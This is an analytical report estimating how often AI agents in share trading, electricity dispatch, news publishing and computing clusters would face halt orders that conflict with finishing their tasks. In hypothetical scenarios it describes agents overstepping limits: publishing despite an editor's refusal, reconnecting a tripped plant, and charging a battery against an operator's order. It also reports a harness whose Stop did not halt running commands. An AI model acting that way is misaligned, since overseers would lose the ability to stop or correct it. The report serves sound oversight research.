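Most of the AI that finance firms use appears to do work other than trading. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that the most common uses were internal, led by process automation at 79% of firms, including pilots and non-agentic AI. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) describes US banks using agents for back-office work and the British bank NatWest testing one that investigates complaints. Multiplying the number of finance firms that use agents by the rate of trading pauses would therefore not give a meaningful estimate of conflicts.

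### Which conditions a market pause meets

A market pause that interrupts an unfinished order meets the first two of the five conditions, because work remains and the halt is authorised. The pause stops the order but usually leaves the agent running, so the agent can still check prices, cancel the order or trade other shares.

Whether the agent learns of the pause in time depends on how it runs. An agent that watches the market continuously can check whether a share is trading. An agent that runs for one minute every 30 minutes would be running during only a fifth of five-minute pauses, because a pause would have to begin during that minute or in the five minutes before it, a window of six minutes in every 30. It would find out about the other pauses afterwards, if at all.

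Few pauses stop the agent from finishing its task. The agent with all-day orders in smaller companies would meet 345 pauses a year, but only about 14 would begin in the last 25 minutes of trading, and some of those would still leave time to finish in the closing auction. For large companies, the average number of pauses in that period rounds to zero, so there could be at most two or three a year.

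The fifth condition rules out nearly all of the remaining cases, because no US venue will trade the share until the pause ends. So the expected number of conflicts from market pauses is close to zero, even for an agent that meets hundreds of them a year. In trading, conflicts are much more likely to come from messages like the risk desk's order to stop buying.

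## How often grid operators change or withdraw dispatch instructions

Electricity supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so grid operators tell power stations, large batteries and some large users how much to produce or consume. These orders are called dispatch instructions. Operators revise them every few minutes, but nearly all of the changes are routine, and orders that could make an agent abandon a task are rare.

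### How dispatch works

In many markets, plant owners submit bids stating how much each plant would supply or consume at each price. The operator's software picks the cheapest combination that the power lines can carry and sends each plant a target. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT (2025), recalculates the targets every five minutes and makes finer adjustments every four seconds.

A five-minute cycle produces 288 targets a day, or 105,120 a year. A language model that takes 45 seconds per turn could not follow a signal updated every four seconds, so ordinary control software has to do that. An AI agent would more plausibly write the bids or plan the day and leave the battery's controller to carry out each target.

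### A battery told not to charge

The Torrens Island battery in South Australia can deliver 250 megawatts (MW) and store 250 megawatt-hours (MWh), so it takes about an hour to fill. On a normal day it makes money by charging when power is cheapest and selling when it is expensive, usually in the evening.

On 11 November 2025, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) replaced that plan because it expected so much rooftop solar power that too little demand would be left for the grid's large plants. AEMO's order kept the battery from charging between 7:30 a.m. and 3:00 p.m., according to Energy-Storage.news' *Grid security trumps battery storage economics as AEMO directs Torrens Island operations* (2025). AEMO's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q1 2026* (2026) explains the purpose of similar orders a few months later. The batteries discharged to an agreed low level and stayed there so that they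 could add demand by charging if a large amount of other demand suddenly disappeared.

Missing the cheapest hour cost the battery's owner AU$5,354, or about AU$21 per MWh of storage. But the battery still had time to charge before the evening. If it had to be full by 6:00 p.m., it had 10.5 hours from 7:30 a.m. The order took up 7.5 of them, leaving three hours for a charge that takes one. Batteries added to the same market in the year to March 2026 take about 2.5 hours to fill on average, so most of them would have had just enough time. A four-hour battery would have been three-quarters full at 6:00 p.m.

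As with the invented battery, whether this is a conflict depends on how the task is worded. An agent that obeys will fail if it was told to charge in the cheapest hour, but not if it was told to have the battery full by six. An agent told to maximise revenue might even prefer to obey, because Energy-Storage.news reports that the owner could be eligible for up to AU$37,895 in compensation for that day, about seven times the loss, though payment isn't guaranteed.

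An agent could also disobey an order by misreading it. When AEMO issued a second direction to the Torrens Island battery on 9 March 2026, it cited an "elevated risk of insufficient demand", according to Energy-Storage.news' *AGL’s Torrens Island BESS in South Australia hit by a second AEMO direction*. Charging adds demand, so an agent that saw only this reason might conclude that charging at once would help the grid. The battery would then be full when the operator needed room to store more energy.

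### Revised targets

Replacing one five-minute target with another doesn't halt anything, because the controller's job is to follow the latest target. The same is true of most instructions in Britain, where plants set their own schedules and the operator, NESO, pays them to deviate. Dyke's *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* reports over 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026.

The number of plants has to be estimated. NESO reported that more than 500 new units had joined the balancing market since April 2021, a 55% increase, which implies a total of about 1,400. The average unit would then have received about 140 actions in June, or nearly five a day, a rate of about 1,700 a year. The estimate is rough because the unit count dates from around the start of 2025 and more units have presumably joined since. Batteries may also receive more instructions than the average unit, since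 instructions to them had risen 940% in a year.

Each of those actions changes a plant's plans, but at a price its owner offered in advance, so for an agent that wrote the offer, the change is more like a sale than an interruption.

NESO also often skips plants that made cheaper offers. It reports that the share of cheaper battery offers it skipped fell from 47% in January 2025 to 42% in December. A skipped battery loses a sale but receives no instruction for an agent to follow or refuse.

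Operators withdraw some instructions before anyone receives them. In California, staff can block a five-minute dispatch if, for example, a faulty meter has given the software bad data. CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), from the market monitor at the state's main grid operator, says these blocks rose by about a third in 2025. It gives the numbers only in a chart whose scale ends at 90 a quarter, so the year's total was below 360 out of 105,120 five-minute intervals, or under 0.35%.

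Staff also block instructions to individual plants. In the operator's own area, 63% of the instructions blocked in 2025 were orders to shut down, so a log of withdrawn instructions would mostly record cancelled shutdown orders.

### Manual orders outside the market

When the market's result would leave the grid unsafe, the operator can give a plant a direct order. Most of these orders require plants to run, not to stop.

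In California, energy from manual orders equaled 0.41% of demand in 2025, up from 0.34% in 2024. About 59% of that energy came from plants that staff had ordered to start up or keep running at their lowest level. The orders also came in clusters. CAISO reported that their volume rose by more than half between November and December and spiked from 24 to 26 December because of a planned transmission outage.

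Texas has a similar procedure for ordering plants to run. McDonald (2026), in *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT*, reports that these orders covered 202 to 613 plant-hours a year from 2017 to 2020, and thousands a year since 2021. One plant running all year logs 8,760 hours, so the total is still small for a grid the size of Texas's. In 2025, ERCOT used the procedure mainly to relieve congested power lines. McDonald adds that the procedure is becoming harder to use well, partly because forecasts of battery charge are often wrong.

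An order to keep a power plant running could still halt an agent's task. If an agent had to shut down a gas plant by noon for maintenance, an order to keep it on until six would stop the agent from finishing. But such tasks are presumably much less common than orders to run.

The neighbouring grids that share California's real-time market publish separate figures for orders to reduce output, which are closer to a halt. In 2025, the energy involved rose 95% in the Pacific Northwest and fell 27% in the region that includes Idaho and Utah. These figures don't show how many orders there were, because one long order to a large plant can involve more energy than dozens of short orders to small ones.

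Australia counts its orders, which it calls directions. AEMC's *The National Electricity Market Reliability & Security Report FY2025* (2026) counts 287 security directions in South Australia and eight in the other states in the year to June 2025, or about 0.8 a day for the whole market. South Australia had 427 the year before.

The number depends heavily on what counts as a direction. In the first three months of 2026, AEMO had gas plants in South Australia running to steady the grid's voltage 54% of the time. It used directions only 1% of the time because contracts with the plants covered the rest. Only the directions appear in the count, although the plants did much the same work under contract.

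Another official figure is roughly six times as high. WattClarity's *Directions up to almost five a day* quotes AEMO's chief executive as saying that the operator gave 1,800 directions to generators in 2024. The two totals cover different 12-month periods, but that can't explain so large a gap. Perhaps one is a count of orders to individual plants and the other is a count of episodes. A difference like that could by itself make an estimate of how often agents are halted six times too high or too low.

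### Curtailment

Grid operators sometimes curtail wind and solar farms, which means holding their output below what they could produce. Australian wind farms lost an average of 78 MW this way in the third quarter of 2025, up from 47 MW a year earlier, according to PV Tech's *Australia’s solar PV and storage sectors drive record Q3 2025 performance*. That loss is around 2% of the 3,845 MW they produced on average in the first quarter of 2026.

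The losses can be much larger in a sunny spring. PV Tech's *Solar, wind curtailment in California up 29% in 2024* (2025) reports that the state's main grid curtailed a record 919,000 MWh in April 2025, an average of nearly 1,300 MW over the month. That is about a fifth of the roughly 6,400 MW that California's solar farms averaged over the whole year. Batteries absorb some of the surplus, but *Big batteries soak up record amounts of energy as big solar floods* (Vorrath, 2026) describes curtailment continuing in Australia in November 2026 even as batteries stored a record amount of energy.

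A wind farm can't make up the output it loses during curtailment, though a battery can often charge later. Even a short curtailment order therefore prevents an agent from meeting a target to sell everything the farm can produce.

Curtailed energy is a poor measure of how often agents are halted, because much of it results from wind and solar farms' own bids. An owner can bid a minimum price, and the farm then sits idle when the market price falls below it. If an agent wrote that bid, leaving the farm idle carries out the agent's own instruction and is not a halt.

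### Emergency orders and demand cuts

During an extreme shortage or after a local equipment failure, an operator may order a network company to cut off customers. AEMC records one such event in Australia's main market in the year to June 2025. In July 2024, after a line failed in northern New South Wales, AEMO ordered 30 MW of demand disconnected and later another 10 MW. The event affected about 28,000 customers over three hours.

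Operators can also pay customers to use less. AEMO's *RERT Quarterly Report Q1 2025* (2025) describes a scheme under which AEMO buys emergency reserves, including cuts in demand, when it forecasts a critical shortfall. The scheme cost AU$19.1 million in the first quarter of 2025 and nothing in the first quarter of 2026. These costs only roughly indicate how often AEMO asks customers to use less, because it can pay for a reserve without using it.

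Shortages have also become rarer in Texas. From 2016 to 2022, the reserves available at short notice fell below 3,000 MW for 30 to 160 hours a year. McDonald reports that they haven't fallen that low since 2023. ERCOT's monthly operations report (2026) lists manual overrides, forced cuts in demand, watches and emergency notices under separate headings, which would help anyone counting actual orders. A count of halts would need to exclude the last two, since they warn the whole market and don't order any particular plant to stop.

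An agent that manages a customer's equipment could face a conflict in such an emergency. Suppose an agent runs the freezers in a cold store and must bring a delivery down to temperature by midnight. A two-hour power cut at 5:00 p.m. may leave enough time, but one at 10:30 p.m. would run past the deadline. If the network company disconnects the whole area, the agent can't keep the freezers running on grid power.

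The table puts the figures on comparable terms where possible.

| Event | Period | Count or volume | Rate | Could it end an agent's task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute targets | Any year | 105,120 per plant | 288 a day | No |
| British balancing actions | June 2026 | Over 200,000 | About 140 per unit | Rarely |
| Blocked five-minute dispatches, California | 2025 | Fewer than 360 | Under 0.35% of intervals | No; plants never receive them |
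| Manual orders, California | 2025 | Published as energy | 0.41% of demand | Seldom; most tell plants to run |
| Orders to run, Texas | Each year since 2021 | Thousands of plant-hours | 8,760 hours is one plant running all year | Seldom |
| Security directions, Australia | Year to June 2025 | 295 | 0.8 a day for the whole market | Sometimes |
| Wind curtailment, Australia | Third quarter of 2025 | 78 MW on average | About 2% of wind output | Yes, if the task is to sell all output |
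| Forced cuts in demand, Australia | Year to June 2025 | 1 event | 1 a year for the whole market | Yes, for customers' agents |

### An estimate for one battery

The best available count for a battery comes from the orders that kept Torrens Island from charging. AEMO's *Directions to SA Generators* lists three days in November 2025 when AEMO directed Torrens Island and three in December when it directed Blyth, another South Australian battery. AEMO's quarterly report adds two days for Torrens Island and one for Blyth in the first three months of 2026. Torrens Island was the first battery in the market to receive such an order, so from April 2025 to March 2026 there were at least five such days for Torrens Island and four for Blyth.

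Most batteries received no orders. AEMO's *How Australia's energy markets are evolving* puts the market's grid-scale batteries at more than 9,000 MW, equivalent to 36 batteries the size of Torrens Island. Nine days of orders spread over 36 batteries averages one day per battery every four years. The fleet was smaller when AEMO gave the orders, so the true rate was higher, perhaps one day every three years.

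For an agent in charge of Torrens Island, the formula starts with five halts a year. All five orders came on days when the battery would normally have charged, so the agent would have had work in progress each time. If the owner passes every order straight to the agent, it also learns of them all in time. The result then depends on the last two factors:

- If the agent's task is to charge in the cheapest hour and it controls the battery directly, it could meet up to five conflicts a year.
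- If its task is to be full by the evening, it would probably meet none, because the battery needs only an hour.
- If the battery's controller enforces the order, it meets none whatever its task.

Even five conflicts a year is far below the 245 halts that the interruption rate from coding implied for a battery agent that takes one turn an hour. Over 8,760 turns a year, five conflicts is one in about 1,750. Counting every revised target as a halt would be a much worse mistake because it would multiply the five by about 21,000.

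The count of five may not be a good guide to later years. Energy-Storage.news cites a research forecast that these orders will become less common once a new power line links South Australia more strongly to New South Wales. WattClarity's *AEMO directs again in South Australia for Minimum System Load* (2025), written on the second day of the orders, predicted that they would be quite frequent. According to AEMC, rooftop solar is still growing faster than home batteries. This supports the prediction of frequent orders, at least until the line opens.

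### What AI agents can control

Software has traded power from grid batteries for years. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, forecasts prices, submits bids and operates the battery to match. These programs have mostly relied on forecasting and mathematical optimisation. Like the older programs that execute share orders, they aren't AI agents in the sense used here.

A language model could choose the strategy for such a program. One reason to add one is that AEMO publishes its directions as written notices, which a language model can read and an optimiser can't. The agent would then receive the order as a message, which could conflict with its task. What it could do next depends on the access its owner gives it. An agent that only recommends bids has no way to keep charging the battery. One that can submit bids can try to buy power, though the operator's order should override the bid. Only an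 agent that can send commands to the battery itself could charge it despite the order.

Control rooms have mainly used AI for advice. In 2025, California's grid operator planned a trial of a generative AI tool that would read reports of plant outages for its staff. A tool like that helps the people who issue dispatch instructions, so a changed instruction doesn't stop it from finishing its task.

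Home energy is different because the equipment is small and the software often controls it directly. A company can run thousands of home batteries as a single "virtual power plant". According to AEMO, such plants supplied about 8% of the services that keep the grid's frequency stable in Australia's main electricity market in the first quarter of 2026. If an AI agent did this work, most of its halts might come from households instead of the grid operator. For example, a homeowner might tell it to stop selling power from the battery because a storm is coming. The agent could comply and still meet its target by drawing more from other homes, so few of these halts would prevent it from finishing its task.

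### Trips and overrides

Much of the grid's protection works without any message to an agent. When a relay detects a fault, it opens, or "trips", a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second. In the New South Wales event of July 2024, a line tripped and set off further trips, one of which disconnected a small power plant. An agent scheduling that plant would have found out from its readings after the plant had stopped.

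A control-system override works more gently. The operator sends a limit to the plant's controller, which applies it to whatever the agent requests. If the charging limit is zero and the agent requests 200 MW, the battery doesn't charge. The agent keeps running but cannot continue, as in a pause on a stock exchange.

This protection fails if the agent can change it. Operators sometimes need to close a breaker again after a false alarm or adjust a controller's limits for maintenance, and an owner might let an agent do both. That agent would face a choice after a trip, because it could reconnect the plant before anyone had found the fault.

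## How often publishers stop work that is already scheduled or released

Publishers rarely announce that they have held back a story, so publishing has no log of halts like the ones exchanges and grid operators keep. Most existing counts cover work that was already public, and an agent assigned to publish it would have finished by then.

### One story from draft to takedown

Take the earlier example of an agent that writes up a company's results for release at seven o'clock, and suppose that it also handles everything that follows. People can stop the work at many points:

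| Time | What the agent is doing | Possible stop | Before or after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:10 | Drafting | The publisher's lawyer puts the story on legal hold | Before |
| 6:30 | Waiting to publish | The company moves its embargo, the time before which nobody may publish, from seven to eight | Before |
| 6:50 | Waiting to publish | An editor holds the story | Before |
| 7:05 | Sending copies to partner sites and alerts to phones | An editor withdraws the story | After, with follow-on jobs still running |
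| 7:30 | Nothing; its turn has ended | The agency that supplied the photo tells clients to remove it | After |
| Weeks later | Nothing | A court or an online platform has the story taken down | After |

The embargo change delays the story by just an hour, so it prevents the agent from completing its task only if the story had to appear by seven.

The withdrawal at 7:05 is the only stop after release that could cause a conflict, because the agent still has jobs left. Some publishers already automate jobs like these. Press Gazette's *AI in the newsroom at Reuters, Reach, Independent and Metropolis* describes a tool that the British publisher Reach uses to rewrite one story for several local sites. Suppose an agent doing this has published 5 of 12 versions when an editor withdraws the story. It may still be able to publish the other 7.

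An order to stop work may also fail to reach someone doing a later job with the same material. In December 2025, CBS News pulled a *60 Minutes* segment about a prison in El Salvador three hours before broadcast (Salon, 2025). But CBS had already sent a version to Global Television in Canada, which posted it online (Fortune, 2026). The segment stayed up for about two hours. Copies kept circulating while CBS's parent company, Paramount, sent out takedown orders (Fortune, 2025). No AI agent was reportedly involved. An agent that posted the Canadian copy before learning of the halt would not have had to choose between finishing and stopping, because it would already have finished.

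### Stops before release

The best count of stories stopped before release comes from Israel, where news organisations must submit articles on security matters to a military censor, who can ban them or demand cuts. News Times' *Israel’s censor silenced 5,700 reports in 2025* (2026) reports the 2025 figures, which come from a freedom of information request, and +972 Magazine's *Breaking new records, Israel sees unprecedented spike in media censorship* reports the 2024 figures.

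| Period | Articles submitted | Banned | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2023, yearly average | Just under 12,000 | About 320 (2.7%) | About 2,300 (19%) |
| 2024 | 20,770 | 1,635 (7.9%) | 6,265 (30%) |
| 2025 | 17,176 | 753 (4.4%) | 4,974 (29%) |

Only the bans resemble halts, because an article with a paragraph removed can still appear. An agent told to remove the paragraph has a changed task, like a coding agent whose user changes the requirements. Adding the cuts to the bans would raise the 2025 rate from 4.4% to 33%. The censor also reported delaying one article and returning 92 unprocessed, according to Université populaire de Toulouse's *15 articles par jour* (2026), a French translation of +972's own report. The censor didn't explain either category.

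These rates are a poor guide to publishing elsewhere. They cover only articles that editors chose to submit because they touched on security, so the share of all Israeli news that the censor bans must be much lower. Both recent years also included war, and +972 notes that no other country calling itself a Western democracy has a comparable institution.

Britain's DSMA Committee advises journalists on whether a story would endanger national security. UK media asked for its advice 21 times between April and October 2025 (DSMA Committee, 2025) and 19 times in the following six months (DSMA Committee, 2026). Most of these requests may not have prevented publication. The committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2025) describe one article, on the methods of intelligence agencies, that never appeared. Another, on weak points in the fences around military airfields, appeared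 without the airfields' names or locations.

Courts stop even fewer stories. *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) lists three applications to the High Court of England and Wales for new temporary privacy injunctions in the second half of 2025, of which the court granted one. A year earlier, it granted four of the seven it considered. Some of these cases may have involved private individuals instead of publishers. In the United States, a press-freedom tracker cited by the Media Law Resource Center documented 11 court orders in 2023 that barred journalists from publishing, the most since the tracker began counting in 2017.

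None of the British or American figures comes with a total number of stories, so they support only an order-of-magnitude estimate and can't give a rate per story. Official advice and privacy injunctions together affect at most a few dozen stories a year across the British press. Since the press has far more outlets than that, the average outlet would see fewer than one such stop a year.

Holds by editors are presumably much more common than any of these, and they are the stops most likely to reach an agent as a message. A newsroom could count them from the log of its content management system, the software that stores and publishes its stories. It would need to separate the stories an editor stopped from those an editor only rescheduled.

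### Stops after release

News agencies withdraw a photo or story by issuing a kill notice, because deleting their own copy doesn't remove the copies they have sent to other publishers. Mediaite's *Associated Press, Reuters Issue ‘Kill Notice’ For Palace’s ‘Manipulated’ Kate Middleton Photo* reported that when agencies withdrew a manipulated photo of the Princess of Wales in 2024, they asked clients to remove it from all platforms.

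Phil Chetwynd, global news director of the French agency AFP, said in an interview that he wouldn't expect more than about one photo kill, or withdrawal, a month, and perhaps one a year for manipulation. The NZ Herald quotes him but doesn't give the number of photos AFP sends out. His estimate was off the cuff, so it supports only a rough figure of around ten kills a year at a global agency.

An agent at the agency would already have finished sending out the photo when the notice arrived. An agent at a client newspaper might still be building a gallery around it, and the notice would then interrupt unfinished work. But that agent could usually complete the gallery with another picture.

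Corrections are far more frequent. The Toronto Star published 366 in 2011, or about one a day, according to iMediaEthics. That figure is old, covers only print and comes without a total number of articles to compare it with. More importantly, a correction normally leaves the story in place, so it is no more a halt than a revised dispatch target is. In one of the September 2026 corrections listed by ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, editors removed an outdated customer complaint from an article about a credit card company but left the article up.

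Rates are easier to calculate in scholarly publishing because the total number of papers is better known. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) cites earlier studies that found between 2 and 8 retractions per 10,000 papers. The yearly rate passed 20 per 10,000 in 2022, partly because publishers had begun retracting papers in large batches. Retractions usually come long after publication, so an agent that prepared a paper for release would have finished its task months or years earlier. An agent still writing a literature review that relies on a retracted paper would only have to drop the reference.

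Takedowns by courts, censors and platforms also come after release. Israel's censor, for example, ordered the newspaper Haaretz to remove a column that disclosed where Iranian missiles had landed. Even a precise total of takedowns would reveal few conflicts between finishing a task and being halted unless it also recorded which items still had alerts, translations or videos in production.

### What AI agents do in newsrooms

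At large publishers, agents mostly prepare material for people. Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2026* (2026) describes a tool at the publisher Bonnier that lets journalists set up agents to monitor sources, summarise what they find and flag possible stories. The Nordic media group Schibsted has a service that turns published articles into 20-second videos, according to the publishers' association WAN-IFRA (2025). This job starts after publication, so it could still be running when an editor withdraws the story. However, the software company Twipe reports that the agent sends each video to an editor for approval, and that editor would have a reason to reject the video if the story had been withdrawn.

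A small group of outlets hands over much more. Kahn (2026), in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, profiled several in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy. A summary of her report by 72news.ru (2026) puts the worldwide number at around 30, based on a database kept by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya. The outlets differ in who decides on release:

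- **RuntimeWire**, an American technology site, has its founder approve stories. It published one about six minutes after he gave the system a conference transcript, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*.
- **Redazione Zero**, an Italian site, publishes with no human review beforehand. Separate models check the facts and block doubtful stories.
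- **Moj Kraj**, a Croatian local news service, produces about 100 drafts a day and publishes the 20 to 30 that pass automated checks for neutrality and quality.

Moj Kraj's checks reject 70 to 80 drafts a day, or between 25,000 and 29,000 a year. Counting every rejection as a halt could overstate how often agents are halted, because some may have finished their work before their drafts were rejected.

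At Redazione Zero, the publisher, Emilio Salmeri, decides on corrections and withdrawals himself. Readers can object to a story, and he promises an answer within 48 hours, according to Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل غرف التحرير* (2026). The agents gather news each morning, so they have probably finished working on a story by the time he withdraws it.

A conflict is more plausible at VG X, an experimental news app from the Norwegian newspaper VG. It runs around the clock with no editors on shift, according to the newsletter News Machines. Its software groups incoming articles and videos by meaning, and agents write the text. Editors can change the app by giving an agent instructions in plain language. If an editor told an agent to drop a developing story, the agent would receive that message while new articles on the subject were still arriving. As with the battery agent, whether it could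 obey and still complete its task would depend on how the task was worded. It could not do both if its instructions were to cover every major story. VG's chief executive, Gard Steiro, has said that the app probably won't survive as a product.

Elsewhere, human approval is still normal. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, which draws on interviews with 20 newsroom leaders and experts in 13 countries, reports that almost every newsroom treats human oversight as its main safeguard for AI-generated content. It does not give the share of stories that a person must approve. Some newsrooms make exceptions for routine items. According to News Machines, the Swedish local outlet Allt om Norrtälje publishes stories about company registrations and property sales without review and gives readers a button to request corrections.

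### How an approval step changes a halt

When publishing software blocks release until an editor approves a story, an editor who doesn't want the story can decline to approve it. Release never starts, so nobody has to halt it, and an agent whose task was to submit a draft has already succeeded. But if the agent has only been told to ask first, and its login would let it publish anyway, a refusal is an order to stop that the agent could ignore.

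In an invented example, an agent writes 250 stories a year, and its task is to publish each one by a fixed deadline. An editor decides to stop 10 of them for good. If the agent publishes without asking, the editor's message reaches it before release in 3 of those 10 cases.

| Who can publish | When the editor's refusal arrives | Conflicts a year |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, without asking | Before release in 3 of 10 cases | 3 |
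| The agent, which has instructions to ask first | Always while the agent is waiting for an answer | 10 |
| Only the editor | Always before release, but the agent cannot publish | 0 |

An approval step that exists only in the agent's instructions therefore produces the most conflicts, because every refusal comes before the agent has finished its work. It may still be safer than no approval step, since the editor can object to all ten stories in time and the agent will probably obey most refusals.

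The editor may also fail to answer. If the agent stops waiting at 6:59 and publishes, it has broken a rule, but it did not have to choose between finishing the task and being halted, because no one told it to halt. A log that recorded only refusals would not include this case.

Publishers in the European Union have a legal reason to have a person review AI-generated text. Since August 2, 2026, they have had to disclose such text on matters of public interest unless someone has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility. However, the Indian news site Scroll has limited how much AI-assisted work its staff must check because they were getting tired.

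If publishers stop requiring approval for more kinds of story, they will probably withdraw more stories after release, but their agents won't have to choose between finishing and being halted much more often. An agent that needs six minutes for each of 250 stories works only 25 hours a year, or about 0.3% of the time. If an outside complaint arrived at a random moment, the chance that the agent would be working is roughly 1 in 350. An editor watching the queue could be more likely to catch the agent at work, but would have only those six minutes to object.

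## How often computing jobs are stopped before they finish

Agents in trading, energy and publishing all run on servers that operators update, repair and reassign to other work. A restart at the wrong moment can interrupt a share order, a battery's daily plan or a news story. Such interruptions are common in large computing clusters, whose operators publish detailed counts of them. But most end the program without any message reaching the model, so they rarely make an agent choose between finishing its task and being halted.

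### How a platform ends a job

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out spare servers, called Spot Instances, at a discount of up to 90% and reclaims them when it needs the capacity. It usually gives some warning. When a server is at elevated risk of being reclaimed, AWS sends the customer a recommendation to move the work, according to its *Prepare for Spot Instance interruptions*. It also issues a notice two minutes before it stops or terminates the server, according to its *Spot Instance interruption notices*. If the customer has chosen to have the server hibernate instead, hibernation begins as soon as the notice is issued.

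A program can use the two-minute grace period to save its state, a record of its progress, somewhere that will outlast the server. When the period ends, the platform kills whatever is still running. Another server can load the saved state and continue, but a program that saved nothing has to start again.

Two minutes' notice is enough for many agents to finish. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, so if the harness started no new turns after the notice, the work would usually be done before the shutdown. But an agent halfway through a two-hour job would still have almost an hour of work left when the two minutes ended.

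Shared clusters also stop jobs to make room for more urgent ones, which is called preemption. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two clusters at Meta where the scheduler can preempt a job only after it has run for two hours, and where no job may run for more than seven days. If a faulty server ends a job, the scheduler automatically puts the job back in the queue. One fault can therefore interrupt many other people's work. In one case, a job that used 1,024 GPUs (the processors that run AI models) failed and returned to the queue 35 times, which caused 548 preemptions.

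Larger jobs on these clusters typically save their state every hour, so an interruption costs them half an hour of work on average. The earlier deadline sum needs another term for this loss. If L is the working time since the last save, which the job has to repeat, the task survives if

H + L + R ≤ D,

where H is the length of the halt, R is the working time that was left and D is the time until the deadline.

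A platform built for agents can avoid most of the loss when jobs are preempted. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. The agents run their commands in isolated environments called sandboxes, and one unit of the system serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. The scheduler routinely preempts the GPU jobs that train and run the model. In earlier versions, preemption also killed the loop that ran the agent, and the system had to rebuild the agent's progress from a log of its commands. DeepSeek now runs the loop on separate machines. When the system preempts a GPU job, it freezes the agent's sandbox until the next request. An agent could be frozen for hours without any sign of it in the conversation the model reads.

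### What job records show

The table uses scheduler records to compare how jobs ended on the larger of the two Meta clusters, on a university GPU cluster, and at a French physics computing centre. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) describes the university cluster, and *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026) describes the French centre.

| Cluster | Jobs | Completed | Failed | Hit time limit | Cancelled | Preempted |
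|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French physics centre, 2024 | 44.7 million | 82.9% | 12.1% | 1.2% | 3.4% | Not listed |
| Princeton University, 10 days in 2024 | 7,399 | 60.7% | 3.2% | 34.2% | 2.0% | Not listed |
| Meta's larger cluster, 11 months | About 7,200 a day | 60% | 24% | 0.6% | Not given | 10% |

Time limits, cancellations and preemptions count as halts here. Together they account for about 5% of jobs at the French centre, 36% at Princeton and at least 11% at Meta. Failures do not count, because nobody ordered the job to stop. At the French centre, the median failed job lasted 38 seconds, and a typical cause was a missing file or software library.

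Princeton's figure is so high because a third of its jobs reached the time limit their users had requested. Sheinberg and colleagues think many users underestimated how long their jobs would take, but note that some intended their jobs to run until the limit, for instance because the jobs save their state and continue later.

Most of these jobs were not AI agents. The most direct count for agents comes from *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation of small coding agents. The researchers started 4,644 jobs over about 21 hours, and 24 of them (0.5%) were interrupted. They recorded no preemptions. Eight of the 24 interrupted jobs, a third, left no entry in the results, so the researchers could count them only from the list of jobs they had started.

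That rate comes from one team's work on one day. The agent took four minutes or less in 94% of the completed runs, so the rate could be much higher for an agent that works for hours.

Long jobs seem to be halted more often. In the clusters covered by *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), users cancelled only about 7% of jobs, but those jobs used over 60% of GPU resources. Some users cancelled because they got the performance they wanted sooner than expected or realised their settings were poor. Others paused a job to adjust it, or found that it had stalled without an error message. People who run agents for days will have similar reasons to stop them.

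Hardware faults also affect long jobs most, but this matters less for agents, because an agent's harness usually needs only one server. On Meta's larger cluster, such faults affected 0.2% of jobs and 18.7% of running time, because a job spread over thousands of GPUs can stop when any one of them breaks. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) covers 1.4 million jobs run on GPU servers over two and a half years. About a quarter did not succeed, but GPU errors caused only 4,322 failures, or 0.3% of all jobs.

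Older records show similar waste but are a poor guide to current rates. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) found that failed jobs used over a third of GPU time in records from a Microsoft cluster, but 9.3% in records from the Chinese company SenseTime.

### How often cloud companies reclaim servers

AWS publishes an interruption rate for its discounted servers, but it is unclear what the rate is a percentage of. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot Instances* puts the average rate at under 5% historically and adds that a customer's own rate depends on how much capacity is available at the time. The documentation for grailbio's *spotadvisor*, a tool that reads AWS's figures, quotes a definition based on how much capacity AWS reclaimed over the previous month, with bands from under 5% to over 20%. An AWS blog post instead gives the 5% as the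 share of servers that AWS interrupts before the customer shuts them down.

These definitions could give very different results for a two-hour server rental. Customers no longer have to rely on the average, because AWS began showing them their own interruption counts and rates in January 2026 (AWS, *EC2 Capacity Manager now includes Spot interruption metrics*, 2026).

*GFS* (2025), a study of a scheduler for GPU clusters, calculates the eviction rate differently, dividing the number of times the cluster evicts low-priority tasks by the number of times they run. A task that is evicted once and finishes on its second run has a rate of 50%. After the operator installed the new scheduler in a large production cluster, the overall rate stayed below 10%.

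### What happens when someone presses Stop

People can also stop an agent through its harness. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), based mainly on building a desktop harness called Crewroom, describes what a harness should do when someone presses Stop. The harness should start no more tools and send the model no more requests. If the agent was waiting for permission to do something, the harness should withdraw the request so that clicking "Allow" a moment later doesn't start the action. It should also stop any helper agents the agent started and record who stopped them.

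Crewroom did not fully meet this standard. In three tests, Joshi interrupted the harness four seconds into a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to completion. In 15 of 88 other test runs and related checks of the same mode, processes started by the agent's tools were still alive one second after the harness exited.

If the command had been sending a batch of supplier payments, the payments would have gone out after the treasurer pressed Stop, and the log would show that the agent kept working. But the harness sent the model no new request after the interruption, so the model had no chance to obey or refuse. The fault was in the harness, so it would be wrong to count this as the model refusing to stop.

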